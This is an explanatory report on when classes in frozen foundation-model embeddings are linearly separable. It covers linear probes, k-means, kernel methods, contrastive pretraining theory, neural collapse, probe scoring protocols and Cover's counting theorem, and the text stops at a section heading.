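# Linear separability in foundation-model embeddings: when linear probes and clustering are enough, and when kernel or nonlinear methods are needed

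## The question and the terms it uses

Two groups of points are linearly separable if a flat boundary, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three, separates them completely. Foundation models are large networks that turn an image, a text or a sound recording into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. If the points for healthy and diseased tissue lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary, a simple classifier can tell the two apart, so there is no need to train a large network for the task. Practitioners therefore want to know when simple methods are enough and when a task needs a boundary that bends.

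### Foundation models, encoders and embeddings

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, introduced the term "foundation model" for any model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many different tasks. Examples include BERT, which processes text, and CLIP, which learns from images paired with text. The initial training on broad data is called pretraining. It uses a surrogate task that often has no value of its own and is usually self-supervised, meaning that the right answers come from the data without human labelling. BERT, for example, learns to predict a missing word from the words around it.

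An encoder is a pretrained model used to convert inputs into vectors, with its weights left unchanged ("frozen"). The vector it outputs for an input is that input's embedding. Embedding sizes vary by model. *The Geometry of Saturation* (2026) uses a version of CLIP that outputs 512 numbers per image and a version of DINOv2, a model pretrained only on images, that outputs 384. Many encoders split the input into pieces called tokens and compute a vector for each. Pooling reduces these to one vector, for example by averaging them.

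Instead of keeping the encoder frozen, one can fine-tune it, which means continuing to train its weights on the new task. A frozen encoder requires less computation, and the difference grows with the number of tasks. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DINOv3* that a single pass of an image through a frozen model can serve several tasks, which helps most on small devices. A small classifier on top of an embedding also needs fewer labels because it has few weights to fit. However, a frozen encoder cannot adapt to the task. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) reports that fine-grained tumour segmentation and the detection of rare diseases often need at least partial fine-tuning. Bommasani and colleagues add that every system built on a foundation model inherits its defects.

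### Separability and margin

An embedding $x$ is a vector of $d$ numbers. A hyperplane is a flat boundary made up of the points where $w \cdot x + b = 0$. The vector $w$ sets its orientation and the number $b$ shifts it. Two classes are linearly separable if some $w$ and $b$ make $w \cdot x + b$ positive for every point of one class and negative for every point of the other. Two finite sets of points are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls, the smallest convex shapes that contain them, do not intersect.

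With more than two classes, each class $c$ gets its own linear score $s_c(x) = w_c \cdot x + b_c$, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The classes are linearly separable in this sense if some set of scores classifies every point correctly. The boundary between any two classes lies where their scores are equal, so it is still flat. This condition is weaker than requiring a hyperplane between each class and all the rest. For example, if three classes lie on a line at −1, 0 and 1, no single threshold separates the middle class from the other two, but the scores $-x - 0.5$, $0$ and $x - 0.5$ classify all three points correctly.

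The distance from a point $x$ to a hyperplane is $|w \cdot x + b| / \|w\|$, and the margin is the smallest such distance over all the points. In their work on the support vector machine, Cortes and Vapnik call the separating hyperplane with the largest margin the optimal one. Its position depends only on the training points nearest to it, the support vectors. They show that if the optimal hyperplane separates the training data without error, its expected error on a new example is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. The dimension $d$ does not appear in this bound, so having 512 dimensions does not in itself prevent learning. Doubling every embedding doubles the margin, so margins from different encoders are comparable only after some normalisation, such as rescaling every embedding to length one.

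### Probes, clusters and kernels

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regressor trained on labeled, frozen embeddings. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) uses probes of the form $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the feature vector, $W$ has one row of weights per class, and $b$ has one offset per class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. Training the probe is a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, and it does not change the model. For 512-number embeddings and ten classes, the probe has 5,130 parameters. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, computes scores that are not a linear function of the embedding.

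Clustering groups points without labels. The standard method is k-means, which looks for $k$ groups $S_1, \dots, S_k$ that minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{x \in S_j} \|x - c_j\|^2,$$

where $c_j$ is the mean, or centroid, of group $S_j$. The usual procedure, Lloyd's algorithm, starts from $k$ initial centroids and alternates two steps:

1. Assignment: give each point to its nearest centroid.
2. Refinement: move each centroid to the mean of the points it now has.

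The procedure stops when the centroids no longer move. *Breathing K-Means* (2020) notes that this happens after finitely many steps, but that the quality of the result can vary enormously with the starting centroids. Practitioners therefore usually run k-means several times and keep the solution with the lowest sum.

The boundaries between k-means clusters are also flat. A point $x$ is nearer to centroid $c_1$ than to centroid $c_2$ exactly when $2c_1 \cdot x - \|c_1\|^2$ exceeds $2c_2 \cdot x - \|c_2\|^2$. So k-means assigns each point to the cluster with the highest linear score, using weights that come from the centroids. This report uses "linear clustering" to mean methods that group points without labels and separate the groups with hyperplanes.

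Kernels let linear algorithms produce curved boundaries. *Kernel methods in machine learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008) defines a kernel as a similarity function that satisfies $k(x, x') = \langle \Phi(x), \Phi(x') \rangle$, where the feature map $\Phi$ sends each point into another space, usually one with more dimensions, and the angle brackets denote the inner product there. Many linear algorithms use the data only through inner products. For example, the rule that assigns a new point to the class with the nearer mean needs only the inner products between the new point and the training points, and among the training points themselves. Replacing each inner product with $k$ runs the same rule in the feature space without computing $\Phi$. The boundary is then a hyperplane in the feature space and in general a curved surface in the original one. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,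 $e^{-\|x - x'\|^2 / (2\sigma^2)}$, whose feature space has infinitely many dimensions. The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Spectral clustering also starts from pairwise similarities. It links similar points in a graph and groups them by the leading eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph.

### The XOR example

The exclusive-or (XOR) problem is the classic small example of two classes that no flat boundary can separate. It has four points, (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), each labeled by the sign of the product of its coordinates. The first two are positive and the other two negative, so each class sits on two opposite corners of a square.

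Suppose a line $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b = 0$ separated the two classes. The positive points $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ would require $w_1 + w_2 + b > 0$ and $-w_1 - w_2 + b > 0$, and adding these gives $b > 0$. The negative points $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ would require $w_1 - w_2 + b < 0$ and $-w_1 + w_2 + b < 0$, and adding these gives $b < 0$. No $b$ satisfies both, so no such line exists.

Adding the product $x_1 x_2$ as a third coordinate moves the positive points to (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1), and the negative points to (1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1). The plane where the third coordinate is zero separates the two classes with a margin of 1. In kernel terms, the feature map is $\Phi(x) = (x_1, x_2, x_1 x_2)$ and the kernel is $k(x, x') = x_1 x_1' + x_2 x_2' + x_1 x_2 x_1' x_2'$.

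In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams credit Minsky and Papert with the careful analysis of what networks without hidden units cannot compute. They then note that XOR, with inputs coded as 0 and 1, becomes linearly separable if we add a third input that equals 1 only when both others are 1. A single hidden unit can supply that input. *Copula Representations and Error Surface Projections for the Exclusive Or Problem* (2019) gives the resulting formula, $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1 x_2$, which reproduces XOR exactly, but also points out that in general nobody knows beforehand which extra input to add. Kernels deal with this by adding many extra coordinates at once. An encoder may also have already computed the useful coordinate in its hidden layers, in which case a linear method on the embedding is enough.

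### Three separate questions

Saying that classes are "linearly separable" in an embedding can mean that a separating hyperplane exists, that a classifier could learn it from the available labels, or that an algorithm without labels would find the same division. The XOR points in their three-dimensional form show how much these meanings differ.

The plane at height zero is a separating hyperplane, but such a hyperplane can exist even when the labels are arbitrary. In $d$ dimensions, $d + 1$ points in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on) are linearly separable under every possible labelling. For example, 513 images with 512-dimensional embeddings would normally be linearly separable even if their labels came from coin flips.

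Learning the hyperplane is harder. Suppose a probe gets labels for (1, 1, 1), (−1, −1, 1) and (1, −1, −1) and has to predict the label of (−1, 1, −1). The maximum-margin plane for the three labelled points has $w = (-1, 1, 2)$ and $b = 1$. It lies about 1.22 from each of them, whereas the correct plane lies 1 away, so the maximum-margin rule selects it. It wrongly gives the fourth point a positive score. By symmetry, the same thing happens whichever label is missing. The bound from Cortes and Vapnik gives no useful guarantee here, because all three labelled points are support vectors.

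The problem is harder without labels. In the three-dimensional version, every pair of points is the same distance apart, so the four points form a regular tetrahedron. There are seven ways to split them into two non-empty groups, and the k-means objective is 8 for all of them, so minimizing it doesn't single out the correct split.

The four-point example is extreme, but the same distinction applies to real datasets with thousands of points. A linear probe can separate classes that clustering fails to recover, so good probe accuracy is not evidence that clustering will work, and a clustering failure does not show that the classes overlap.

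### The scores

Accuracy is the share of points that a classifier labels correctly, and it should be measured on data not used in training. It is misleading when classes are unequal in size. If 95% of patients are healthy, a classifier that labels every patient healthy has 95% accuracy.

Clusters have no class labels, so computing clustering accuracy (ACC) requires matching clusters to classes. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) describes the usual practice, which is to count how many points of each class fall into each cluster and then use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one matching with the most agreement. ACC is the share of points that this matching labels correctly. Because the matching is the best possible, ACC with $K$ clusters and $K$ classes is always at least $1/K$, even for a meaningless clustering.

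Two other clustering scores need no matching. Normalized mutual information (NMI) starts from the mutual information between clusters and classes, which is how much knowing a point's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its class. It divides this by a measure of the uncertainty (entropy) in the two groupings, so that the score runs from 0 to 1. *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Clustering* (2022) uses the mean of the two entropies as the divisor, while *Deep Spectral Clustering using Dual Autoencoder Network* (2019) uses the larger one, which gives an equal or lower score. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023) argue in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* that NMI ignores the information in the table of counts, and that its symmetric normalisation makes the score depend spuriously on the algorithm's output.

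The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects the Rand index for chance. The Rand index is the share of pairs of points on which clusters and classes agree, either by keeping the two points together or by keeping them apart. The ARI subtracts the value expected by chance and rescales the result, so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

These scores are not interchangeable. Suppose a dataset has 50 cats and 50 dogs, and each of two clusters holds 40 of one animal and 10 of the other. This clustering has an ACC of 0.80, an ARI of about 0.35 and an NMI of about 0.28.

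The remaining two scores apply to probes. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC does not depend on the threshold $b$, so a probe with the right direction $w$ and a badly placed threshold can have a perfect AUROC and poor accuracy. For numerical targets, such as a patient's age, the usual score is $R^2 = 1 - E/V$, where $E$ is the probe's mean squared error and $V$ is the variance of the true values. The score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the mean. On new data it can be negative, which means the probe does worse than predicting the mean.

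## Why pretraining tends to make classes linearly separable

In the XOR example, one extra coordinate was enough to make two classes separable. Pretraining amounts to a search for such coordinates. Supervised training uses labels to guide the search, but classes often become linearly separable even in self-supervised training, which uses no labels. Researchers have explained this most fully for contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise when two altered copies come from the same input.

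### Contrastive pretraining step by step

SimCLR is a widely used contrastive method for images. One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of images.
2. Make two altered copies, or views, of each image by random cropping, flipping, colour changes, conversion to greyscale and blurring. These alterations are known as augmentations.
3. Pass every view through the network and rescale each output vector to length one.
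4. Compute a loss that is low when two views of the same image (a positive pair) have similar vectors and views of different images (negative pairs) have dissimilar ones.
5. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss.

For a view with vector $z$, a positive partner $z^+$ and negatives $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{z \cdot z^+/\tau}}{e^{z \cdot z^+/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{z \cdot z_i/\tau}},$$

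where the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Suppose there is one negative and $\tau = 0.5$. If $z$ has an inner product of 0.9 with its partner and 0.1 with the negative, the loss is about 0.18. If both inner products are 0.9, it is 0.69.

This formula doesn't use class labels, so photos of two different cats are a negative pair, and the loss pushes them apart just as it pushes a cat away from a lorry. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2025) uses an example to explain why images of the same class should still gather together. Tight crops of two different cars may look alike because each shows only a wheel. Training pulls the wheel crop towards the other views of both cars, which brings the two cars together.

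DINO-family encoders are trained without negative pairs. *PoseBench* (2026) describes their training as teaching a student network to match a teacher network's output on different crops of the same image. The theory below is about contrastive losses, but both approaches train the network to produce similar outputs for different views of an image.

### The augmentation graph

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, used the idea of shared views to prove a theorem about linear probes. Their graph has a point for every possible view of every possible image. The weight $w_{xx'}$ of the link between views $x$ and $x'$ is the probability of getting this pair by picking a random image and drawing two views of it. The link between a crop of a cat and a crop of a dog has a weight of almost zero. Images of two very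 different French bulldogs may share no view, but a chain of images of intermediate bulldogs can still connect them.

Let $w_x$ be the total weight of the links at $x$. The normalised adjacency matrix $\bar{A}$ has the entries $w_{xx'} / \sqrt{w_x w_{x'}}$. Classical spectral clustering would compute its leading eigenvectors and use them as coordinates, but the matrix has a row for every possible view, so nobody could store it. HaoChen and colleagues show that a network $f$ can learn the same coordinates by minimising the spectral contrastive loss

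$$\mathcal{L}(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x) \cdot f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[(f(x) \cdot f(x^-))^2\right],$$

where $x$ and $x^+$ are views of one image and $x^-$ is an independently drawn view.

The derivation is short. Let $F$ be a matrix with one row $\sqrt{w_x}\, f(x)$ for each view, and look for the $F$ that makes $FF^\top$ as close as possible to $\bar{A}$. The squared error is

$$\sum_{x,x'} \left(\frac{w_{xx'}}{\sqrt{w_x w_{x'}}} - \sqrt{w_x w_{x'}}\, f(x) \cdot f(x')\right)^2.$$

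Expanding the square gives a constant, plus $-2\sum w_{xx'} f(x) \cdot f(x')$, plus $\sum w_x w_{x'} (f(x) \cdot f(x'))^2$. Since $w_{xx'}$ is the probability of a positive pair and $w_x w_{x'}$ is the probability of an independent pair, the last two terms sum to $\mathcal{L}(f)$. By a standard result on low-rank approximation, the best $F$ with $k$ columns consists of the top $k$ eigenvectors of $\bar{A}$, rescaled and possibly rotated. Neither change matters to a linear probe, because the probe can undo both in its weights.

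In a small example, cat image 1 has the views $a$ and $b$, cat image 2 has $b$ and $c$, dog image 3 has $d$ and $e$, and dog image 4 has $e$ and $f$. All images are equally likely, and so are the two views of each. With $k = 2$, the minimiser places all three cat views at $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$ and all three dog views at $(0, \sqrt{2})$, up to a rotation. Views $a$ and $c$ never occur as a pair, but they have the same embedding because both are paired with $b$.

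If the images share no views, the matrix has four leading eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue, and any two directions in the space they span minimise the loss. One minimiser puts the two cats together. Another puts cat 1 with dog 3 and cat 2 with dog 4, and no probe on that embedding does better than chance.

### The bound on linear-probe error

The theorem needs assumptions that exclude the bad case:

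- The views of different classes hardly mix. Some classifier can recover the label from a single view with an error of at most $\alpha$.
- The graph has at most $m$ clusters, each well connected inside. Any split into $m+1$ parts has at least one part with a share of at least $\rho$ of its link weight leading outside.
- The network is flexible enough to represent a minimiser of the loss.
- The embedding has more than $2m$ dimensions, and at least twice as many as there are classes.

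The best linear probe then has an error of at most $\alpha/\rho^2$, up to constants and logarithmic factors. The number of classes need not equal the number of clusters. If every dog breed forms its own cluster, a probe can still learn "dog" by giving all the breeds the same label.

For two classes and equally likely views, the proof represents the labels as a vector of zeros and ones, one per view. Two views of an image rarely have different labels, so this vector changes little along the links of the graph. Such vectors are mostly combinations of the leading eigenvectors, so some linear function of the embedding matches the labels with a mean squared error of at most $\alpha/\lambda_{k+1}$. Here $\lambda_{k+1}$ is one minus the $(k+1)$-th largest eigenvalue of $\bar{A}$, and it is large when the graph has no more than about $k/2$ clusters. With $\alpha = 0.0001$ and $\lambda_{k+1} = 0.1$,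 the mean squared error is at most 0.001. A prediction thresholded at one half is wrong only where the squared error is at least 0.25, so at most 0.4% of the views are misclassified.

These results show that a good hyperplane exists, but HaoChen and colleagues point out that the size of its margin is unclear. They therefore prove a separate result for probes trained on $n$ labelled examples. The part of the error due to limited labels shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. It depends on the number of classes and dimensions but not on the encoder's complexity, which is why a large network can need few labels after pretraining.

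Zhang and colleagues prove a related result for a loss closer to SimCLR's. Their classifier is simpler than a trained probe, since it uses the mean embedding of each class as that class's weight vector. Its loss is at most the contrastive loss plus

$$2D\varepsilon + 4\sqrt{\alpha} + e/\sqrt{M}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the probability that two views of one image differ in label, and $M$ is the number of negatives. $D$ is the largest radius of any class's graph, where the radius is the number of links from the graph's centre to its farthest image. $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance between the embeddings of a positive pair. The guarantee is therefore weaker for a class whose images connect only through long chains. Using finitely many negatives weakens it only slightly, since the last term is 0.04 with 4,096 negatives.

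### A linear probe on a learned kernel

The inner product of two embeddings, $k(x, x') = f(x) \cdot f(x')$, is a kernel whose feature map is the encoder $f$. When a linear probe is trained with the usual penalty on large weights, its weight vector is a weighted sum of the training embeddings. Its score for a new input is therefore $\sum_i a_i\, k(x_i, x) + b$, which is the form of a kernel machine such as a support vector machine. A linear probe on a frozen encoder is thus already a kernel method on the original images, with most of the nonlinear processing done by the encoder.

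Unlike a Gaussian kernel on pixels, this kernel comes from data. The derivation above shows that the spectral contrastive loss fits $f(x) \cdot f(x')$ to the ratio $w_{xx'} / (w_x w_{x'})$, which measures how much more often two views come from the same image than chance would predict. In the cat and dog example, this ratio is 4 for $a$ with itself, 2 for $a$ with $b$, and 0 for $a$ with $c$. Limiting the embedding to two dimensions makes the best fit 2 for all three pairs, so the kernel treats $a$ and $c$ as alike.

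In *Non-Parametric Representation Learning with Kernels*, Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2023) replaced the neural network with a kernel machine trained on contrastive losses. For a simple contrastive loss, the solution is given in closed form by the top eigenvectors of a matrix built from kernel values. In their tests, these models classified at least as well as the original features and kernel principal component analysis. They also cite Johnson, Hanchi and Maddison (2022), who interpret minimising certain contrastive losses as learning a kernel that approximates a fixed one defined by the positive pairs.

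A pretrained embedding already acts as a kernel, so using a kernel method on top of it adds a second one. A task needs that second kernel only if pretraining left structure that is still nonlinear in the embedding.

### How separation emerges during training

A low loss does not guarantee a good embedding, as the case without shared views showed. In *Dynamics Over Landscape*, Calder and Lee (2026) prove that SimCLR's loss has many stable local minima in which points from different classes collapse onto the same spots. They therefore look to how gradient descent moves a network to explain why training produces good embeddings.

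Adjusting the weights to change the output for one input also changes the outputs for others. The size of the change in the output for input $i$ from a training step at input $j$ is $K_{ij}$, the inner product of the gradients of the two outputs with respect to the weights. Calder and Lee call the matrix $K$ the neural kernel, and it changes during training. For two classes of equal size, they define the alignment $\delta$ as the sum of the within-class entries of $K$ minus the sum of the cross-class entries, divided by the number of views. The alignment is therefore large when the entries of $K$ are high within each class and low between classes.

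Their theorem covers a simplified SimCLR in which the network outputs a single number per view. It assumes that training starts with small outputs and that augmentations connect each class well. If $\delta$ is large enough, the distance between the two classes grows exponentially and exceeds the spread within them in finite time. This separation is weak, since some points may still lie on the wrong side. To separate every pair of points, the distance must exceed the spread by a factor that grows with the amount of data. With 100 images and two views each, the excess must be more than nine times the spread.

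The theorem does not explain why $\delta$ becomes large, and Calder and Lee leave that question open, but $\delta$ does become large in their experiments. The block pattern in $K$ is visible before training when the two classes start out well separated, while for two concentric rings it is absent at first and sharp after 5,000 iterations. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 photos of dogs and boats, on simulated heat flow and on film reviews, and each time $\delta$ rose sharply before the classes separated. This order is consistent with the theorem but does not prove that the rise in $\delta$ caused the separation.

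The initial scale of the outputs also affects how quickly clusters separate. With outputs initially spread over 0.02 and a temperature of 0.1, a network separated simple clusters in 20 iterations. With a spread of 1 and a temperature of 0.01, it took more than 3,000. At a temperature of 0.001, the clusters had not begun to separate after 10,000 iterations.

To study augmentations, Calder and Lee used three concentric rings of 50 points each, with radii of 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6. No straight line separates the rings. They trained the same small network for 5,000 iterations with different ways of making views:

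| Augmentation | Result |
|---|---|
| Rotation by any angle | Three classes separate in under 1,000 iterations |
| Rotation by up to 45° either way | Three classes separate after about 2,500 iterations |
| Rotation within the same half of the ring | Six clusters, two for each ring |
| Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.2 | No separation |

The rotations have the effects that the graph theory predicts. Small rotations connect each ring only through long chains, which slows the process. Rotations confined to half a ring cut the graph in two, so the network learns half-rings as if they were classes. Given enough dimensions, a linear probe could merge the halves, by the argument about dog breeds, but nothing would lead a clustering algorithm set to find three groups to merge them.

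Calder and Lee attribute the failure with Gaussian noise to a lack of overlap between neighbouring points on a ring. But points on the largest ring are on average 0.2 apart, the same as the standard deviation of the noise, so neighbours should overlap a good deal. The rings are only 0.6 apart, so the noise also produces views that could belong to either ring. Mixing between classes may therefore contribute to the failure as much as a lack of overlap within them.

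### Labels and captions

Supervised training encourages linear separation more directly. The last layer of a standard classification network is a linear classifier, and the usual cross-entropy loss is low only if that layer gives the correct class the highest score. The layers below it are in effect an encoder trained together with a linear probe.

Training often continues after the network classifies every training example correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020 what then happens to the inputs of the last layer, and called it neural collapse:

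- The embeddings of each class shrink towards their mean.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and equally far apart. With $C$ classes, the cosine between any two is $-1/(C-1)$, so three means sit 120° apart.
- The classifier's weight vectors line up with the class means.
- The classifier's decision becomes the same as picking the nearest class mean.

A linear probe can easily separate collapsed classes, and so can k-means, because the classes are tight and evenly spaced. But this applies only to the classes in the training labels. A network trained on the label "dog" that collapsed completely would give every training photo of a dog the same vector, so no probe, linear or nonlinear, could tell the breeds apart. Real networks only approach complete collapse.

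CLIP trains an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$, both with unit-length outputs, on images paired with captions. In each batch of $N$ pairs, the model learns to pick the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. The score of caption $t$ for image $x$ is $f(x) \cdot g(t) / \tau$, where $\tau$ is a temperature. This score is linear in the image embedding, with weight vector $g(t)/\tau$. Training therefore solves a linear classification problem with new classes in every batch, and images with similar captions end up on the same side of many hyperplanes.

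CLIP can also classify images without labelled examples ("zero-shot"). The user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and the text encoder turns it into a weight vector $w_c = g(t_c)$. The prediction is the class with the highest $w_c \cdot f(x)$. This is a linear classifier with no offset, so the best linear classifier for a dataset must be at least as accurate. A probe trained on a handful of labels may do worse than the text-based weights, because it has to estimate its weights from those few examples.

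### Measured separability

The standard measure of linear separability is a linear probe's accuracy on ImageNet-1k, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Siméoni and colleagues find that self-supervised encoders have reached the same plateau on this measure as supervised and text-supervised ones. They describe DINOv2 as the first self-supervised model to match or surpass open-source versions of CLIP on a range of tasks. Its successor, DINOv3, has 7 billion parameters and performs about as well as CLIP's descendants on tasks with one label per image, and much better on tasks that need an output for every part of the image. A distilled version with about 300 million parameters comes close to the full model on many tasks. Evidently, an encoder can make common object categories linearly separable without training on captions.

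Reported probe scores depend on how carefully the probe is trained. *CanViT* (2026) trained new linear probes on five of the smaller DINOv3 models, and all of them matched or exceeded the best accuracy the DINOv3 team had reported for those models on ImageNet-ReaL, a relabelled version of the test images. The embeddings were the same, so a published score is a lower bound on how linearly separable the classes are.

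Protocols also differ between the encoders of 2026:

- *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) averages the image tokens, fits the probe on 50 images per class and chooses the penalty on a held-out tenth of them.
- *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) trains one probe on the average of the patch tokens and another on the CLS token, which summarises the whole image, and gives the higher of the two scores.
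- *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) trains on randomly cropped and flipped images and reports the best result over several learning rates.

These choices may cause part of any gap between scores from different papers, so comparing encoders requires running them all through the same protocol.

Another caveat is that developers chose some pretraining images for their similarity to benchmark images. DINOv2's developers built its pretraining collection by retrieving web images similar to a set of seed images. According to *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the seeds included the training splits of nine common benchmarks, among them ImageNet, Food101, Oxford Pets and Stanford Cars. The developers removed near-duplicates of test images. DINOv3's developers also used retrieval, but they did not list the seed datasets or say whether they removed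 duplicates, and they added ImageNet-1k itself to the training data. No labels leaked this way, but a high score on these benchmarks shows separability for the kinds of images the developers sought out, so a hospital or factory with unusual images should run its own probe.

### Do views of the same class overlap?

The graph theory depends on different images in a class sharing views. In *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. They trained a network on the 5,000 images of one class to identify which image a given view came from. This would be impossible if the views overlapped much, but the network was right more than 99.5% of the time for every set of augmentations they tried.

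Saunshi and colleagues show that if a view's source image can be identified with an error of $\tau$, then $\lambda_{k+1}$ is at most about $2\tau$ when the embedding has far fewer dimensions than there are images. An error of 0.5% therefore limits $\lambda_{k+1}$ to about 0.01. The theorem's bound on the probe's error divides by $\lambda_{k+1}$, so it becomes much weaker. If views of different images don't overlap, the bound guarantees nothing, and any encoder has a counterpart with an equal or lower loss and close to chance accuracy, as in the example where each cat landed on a dog.

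HaoChen and colleagues partly answer this, because they assume overlap only in the graph of all possible images and note that two images in an actual dataset almost never share a view. A test with 5,000 images therefore can't rule out chains of overlap through images outside the sample. But Saunshi and colleagues also removed overlap entirely by adding a few pseudorandom pixels to each image that identify it in all its views. A ResNet-18, which is a convolutional network, still learned embeddings on which a linear probe did well. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer reached a much lower contrastive loss, but linear probes on their embeddings had nearly chance accuracy. Overlap therefore isn't necessary, and which of the many low-loss solutions training finds depends on the architecture.

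The effect also appears in a setting simple enough to analyse. The inputs are strings of +1s and −1s, the label depends only on the first few entries, and the augmentation shrinks all the other entries by a random factor.

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible, good solution | 4.939 | 100% |
| Best possible, bad solution | 4.939 | 50% |
| Small neural network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
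| Same network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear map | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear map has the highest loss but nearly perfect accuracy, because it is too simple to represent the bad solution. On news articles, a bag-of-words encoder, which ignores word order, reached about 90% accuracy, while a transformer did poorly under some augmentations.

Zhang and colleagues found more support for overlap, but they measured it differently. They linked two CIFAR-10 images if a pretrained network gave any of their views similar embeddings. With hardly any cropping, most images had no links and a linear probe reached 25% accuracy. With the usual crops, 96.4% of the links joined images of the same class and accuracy was 75%. With crops of 1 to 3% of the image, 87.6% of the links crossed classes and accuracy fell to 29%. So a network can give similar embeddings to views that differ pixel by pixel,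 and this looser overlap is probably the kind that matters. Both results fit Calder and Lee's picture, in which the neural kernel determines which inputs move together.

Even then, classes need not be compact. *How does Contrastive Learning Organize Images?* (2023) argues that contrastive learning gives similar vectors to images that look similar, whatever their class, so each class consists of locally dense patches. The paper proposes replacing the linear classifier with one that follows links between neighbouring images.

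### Properties that augmentation removes

Pretraining with an augmentation trains the network to ignore certain differences, which makes tasks that depend on those differences harder. Suppose two equally common classes differ only in a property that the augmentation randomises completely. Their views then have the same distribution, so no classifier can recover the label from a view, and $\alpha$ is one half, which makes the bound useless. An encoder that was exactly invariant to the augmentation would give both classes the same embeddings, so a kernel method or neural network on top would fail just as a linear probe would.

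Training with colour changes and greyscale conversion discourages an encoder from separating ripe from unripe fruit, or two flower species that differ only in hue. Horizontal flips discourage it from separating left from right, which matters for reading arrows or telling which side of the body a scan shows. In the ring data, full rotation separated the three rings fastest, but it also makes a point's angle useless as a feature, so telling the upper half of a ring from the lower half would need a different augmentation.

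Random crops should likewise remove information about an object's position in the frame, but much of it remains. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) fitted linear probes to frozen DINOv3 embeddings to predict 12 position variables in two image collections, and reached an average $R^2$ of 0.88 from the CLS token and 0.82 from the averaged patches. An untrained network of the same design reached 0.66 with a tuned penalty, so part of that score comes from the architecture and the probe. Training encourages invariance but doesn't guarantee it, so whether a given encoder retains a given property has to be measured.

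## What a linear probe needs, and what its success shows

A probe's score depends on the number of labelled examples and the form of the probe as well as on the embedding. A probe with at least as many weights as labelled examples can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so a perfect score on its training set is not evidence that the embedding encodes the labels.

### How often arbitrary labels are separable

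Suppose $p$ points lie in $N$ dimensions in general position, which here means that any $N$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. There are $2^p$ ways to divide them into two classes. In 1965 Thomas Cover published a formula for how many of these labellings a hyperplane through the origin can separate:

$$C(p, N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \binom{p-1}{i}.$$

Cover and Efron note that Steiner proved the result in two and three dimensions in 1826, and that Schläfli later extended it to any number of dimensions.

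Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. For some separable labellings of the first $p$ points, a separating hyperplane can pass exactly through the new point. Shifting that hyperplane slightly can put the new point in either class, so each of these labellings extends to two labellings of $p+1$ points, while every other separable labelling extends to only one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point removes one dimension, so $C(p, N-1)$ labellings count twice, which gives $C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N-1)$. In the plane, a line through the origin can produce all 4 labellings of two points, 6 of the 8 labellings of three points, and 8 of the 16 labellings of four points.

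Many vision encoders output 768 numbers per image. For that size, the formula gives:

| Points | Share of labellings that are separable |
|---|---|
| 768 or fewer | 100% |
| 1,400 | 99.99% |
| 1,536 | 50% |
| 1,700 | 0.003% |

The first row follows from simple algebra. A probe with 768 weights can solve 768 independent linear equations exactly, so it can give each point the score its label requires. The same argument covers multiclass and regression probes. An offset $b$ acts as one extra dimension, which is why 513 points in 512 dimensions were always separable in the earlier example.

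A linear probe on 768-dimensional embeddings of a hospital's 500 scans can reach 100% training accuracy whatever the diagnoses, because there are more dimensions than scans. With 5,000 scans, a probe would practically never separate random labels perfectly. Perfect separation of the real diagnoses would still not show that the probe detects the disease, because it could be detecting something that goes along with the diagnosis, such as the scanner model.

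### Margin and length

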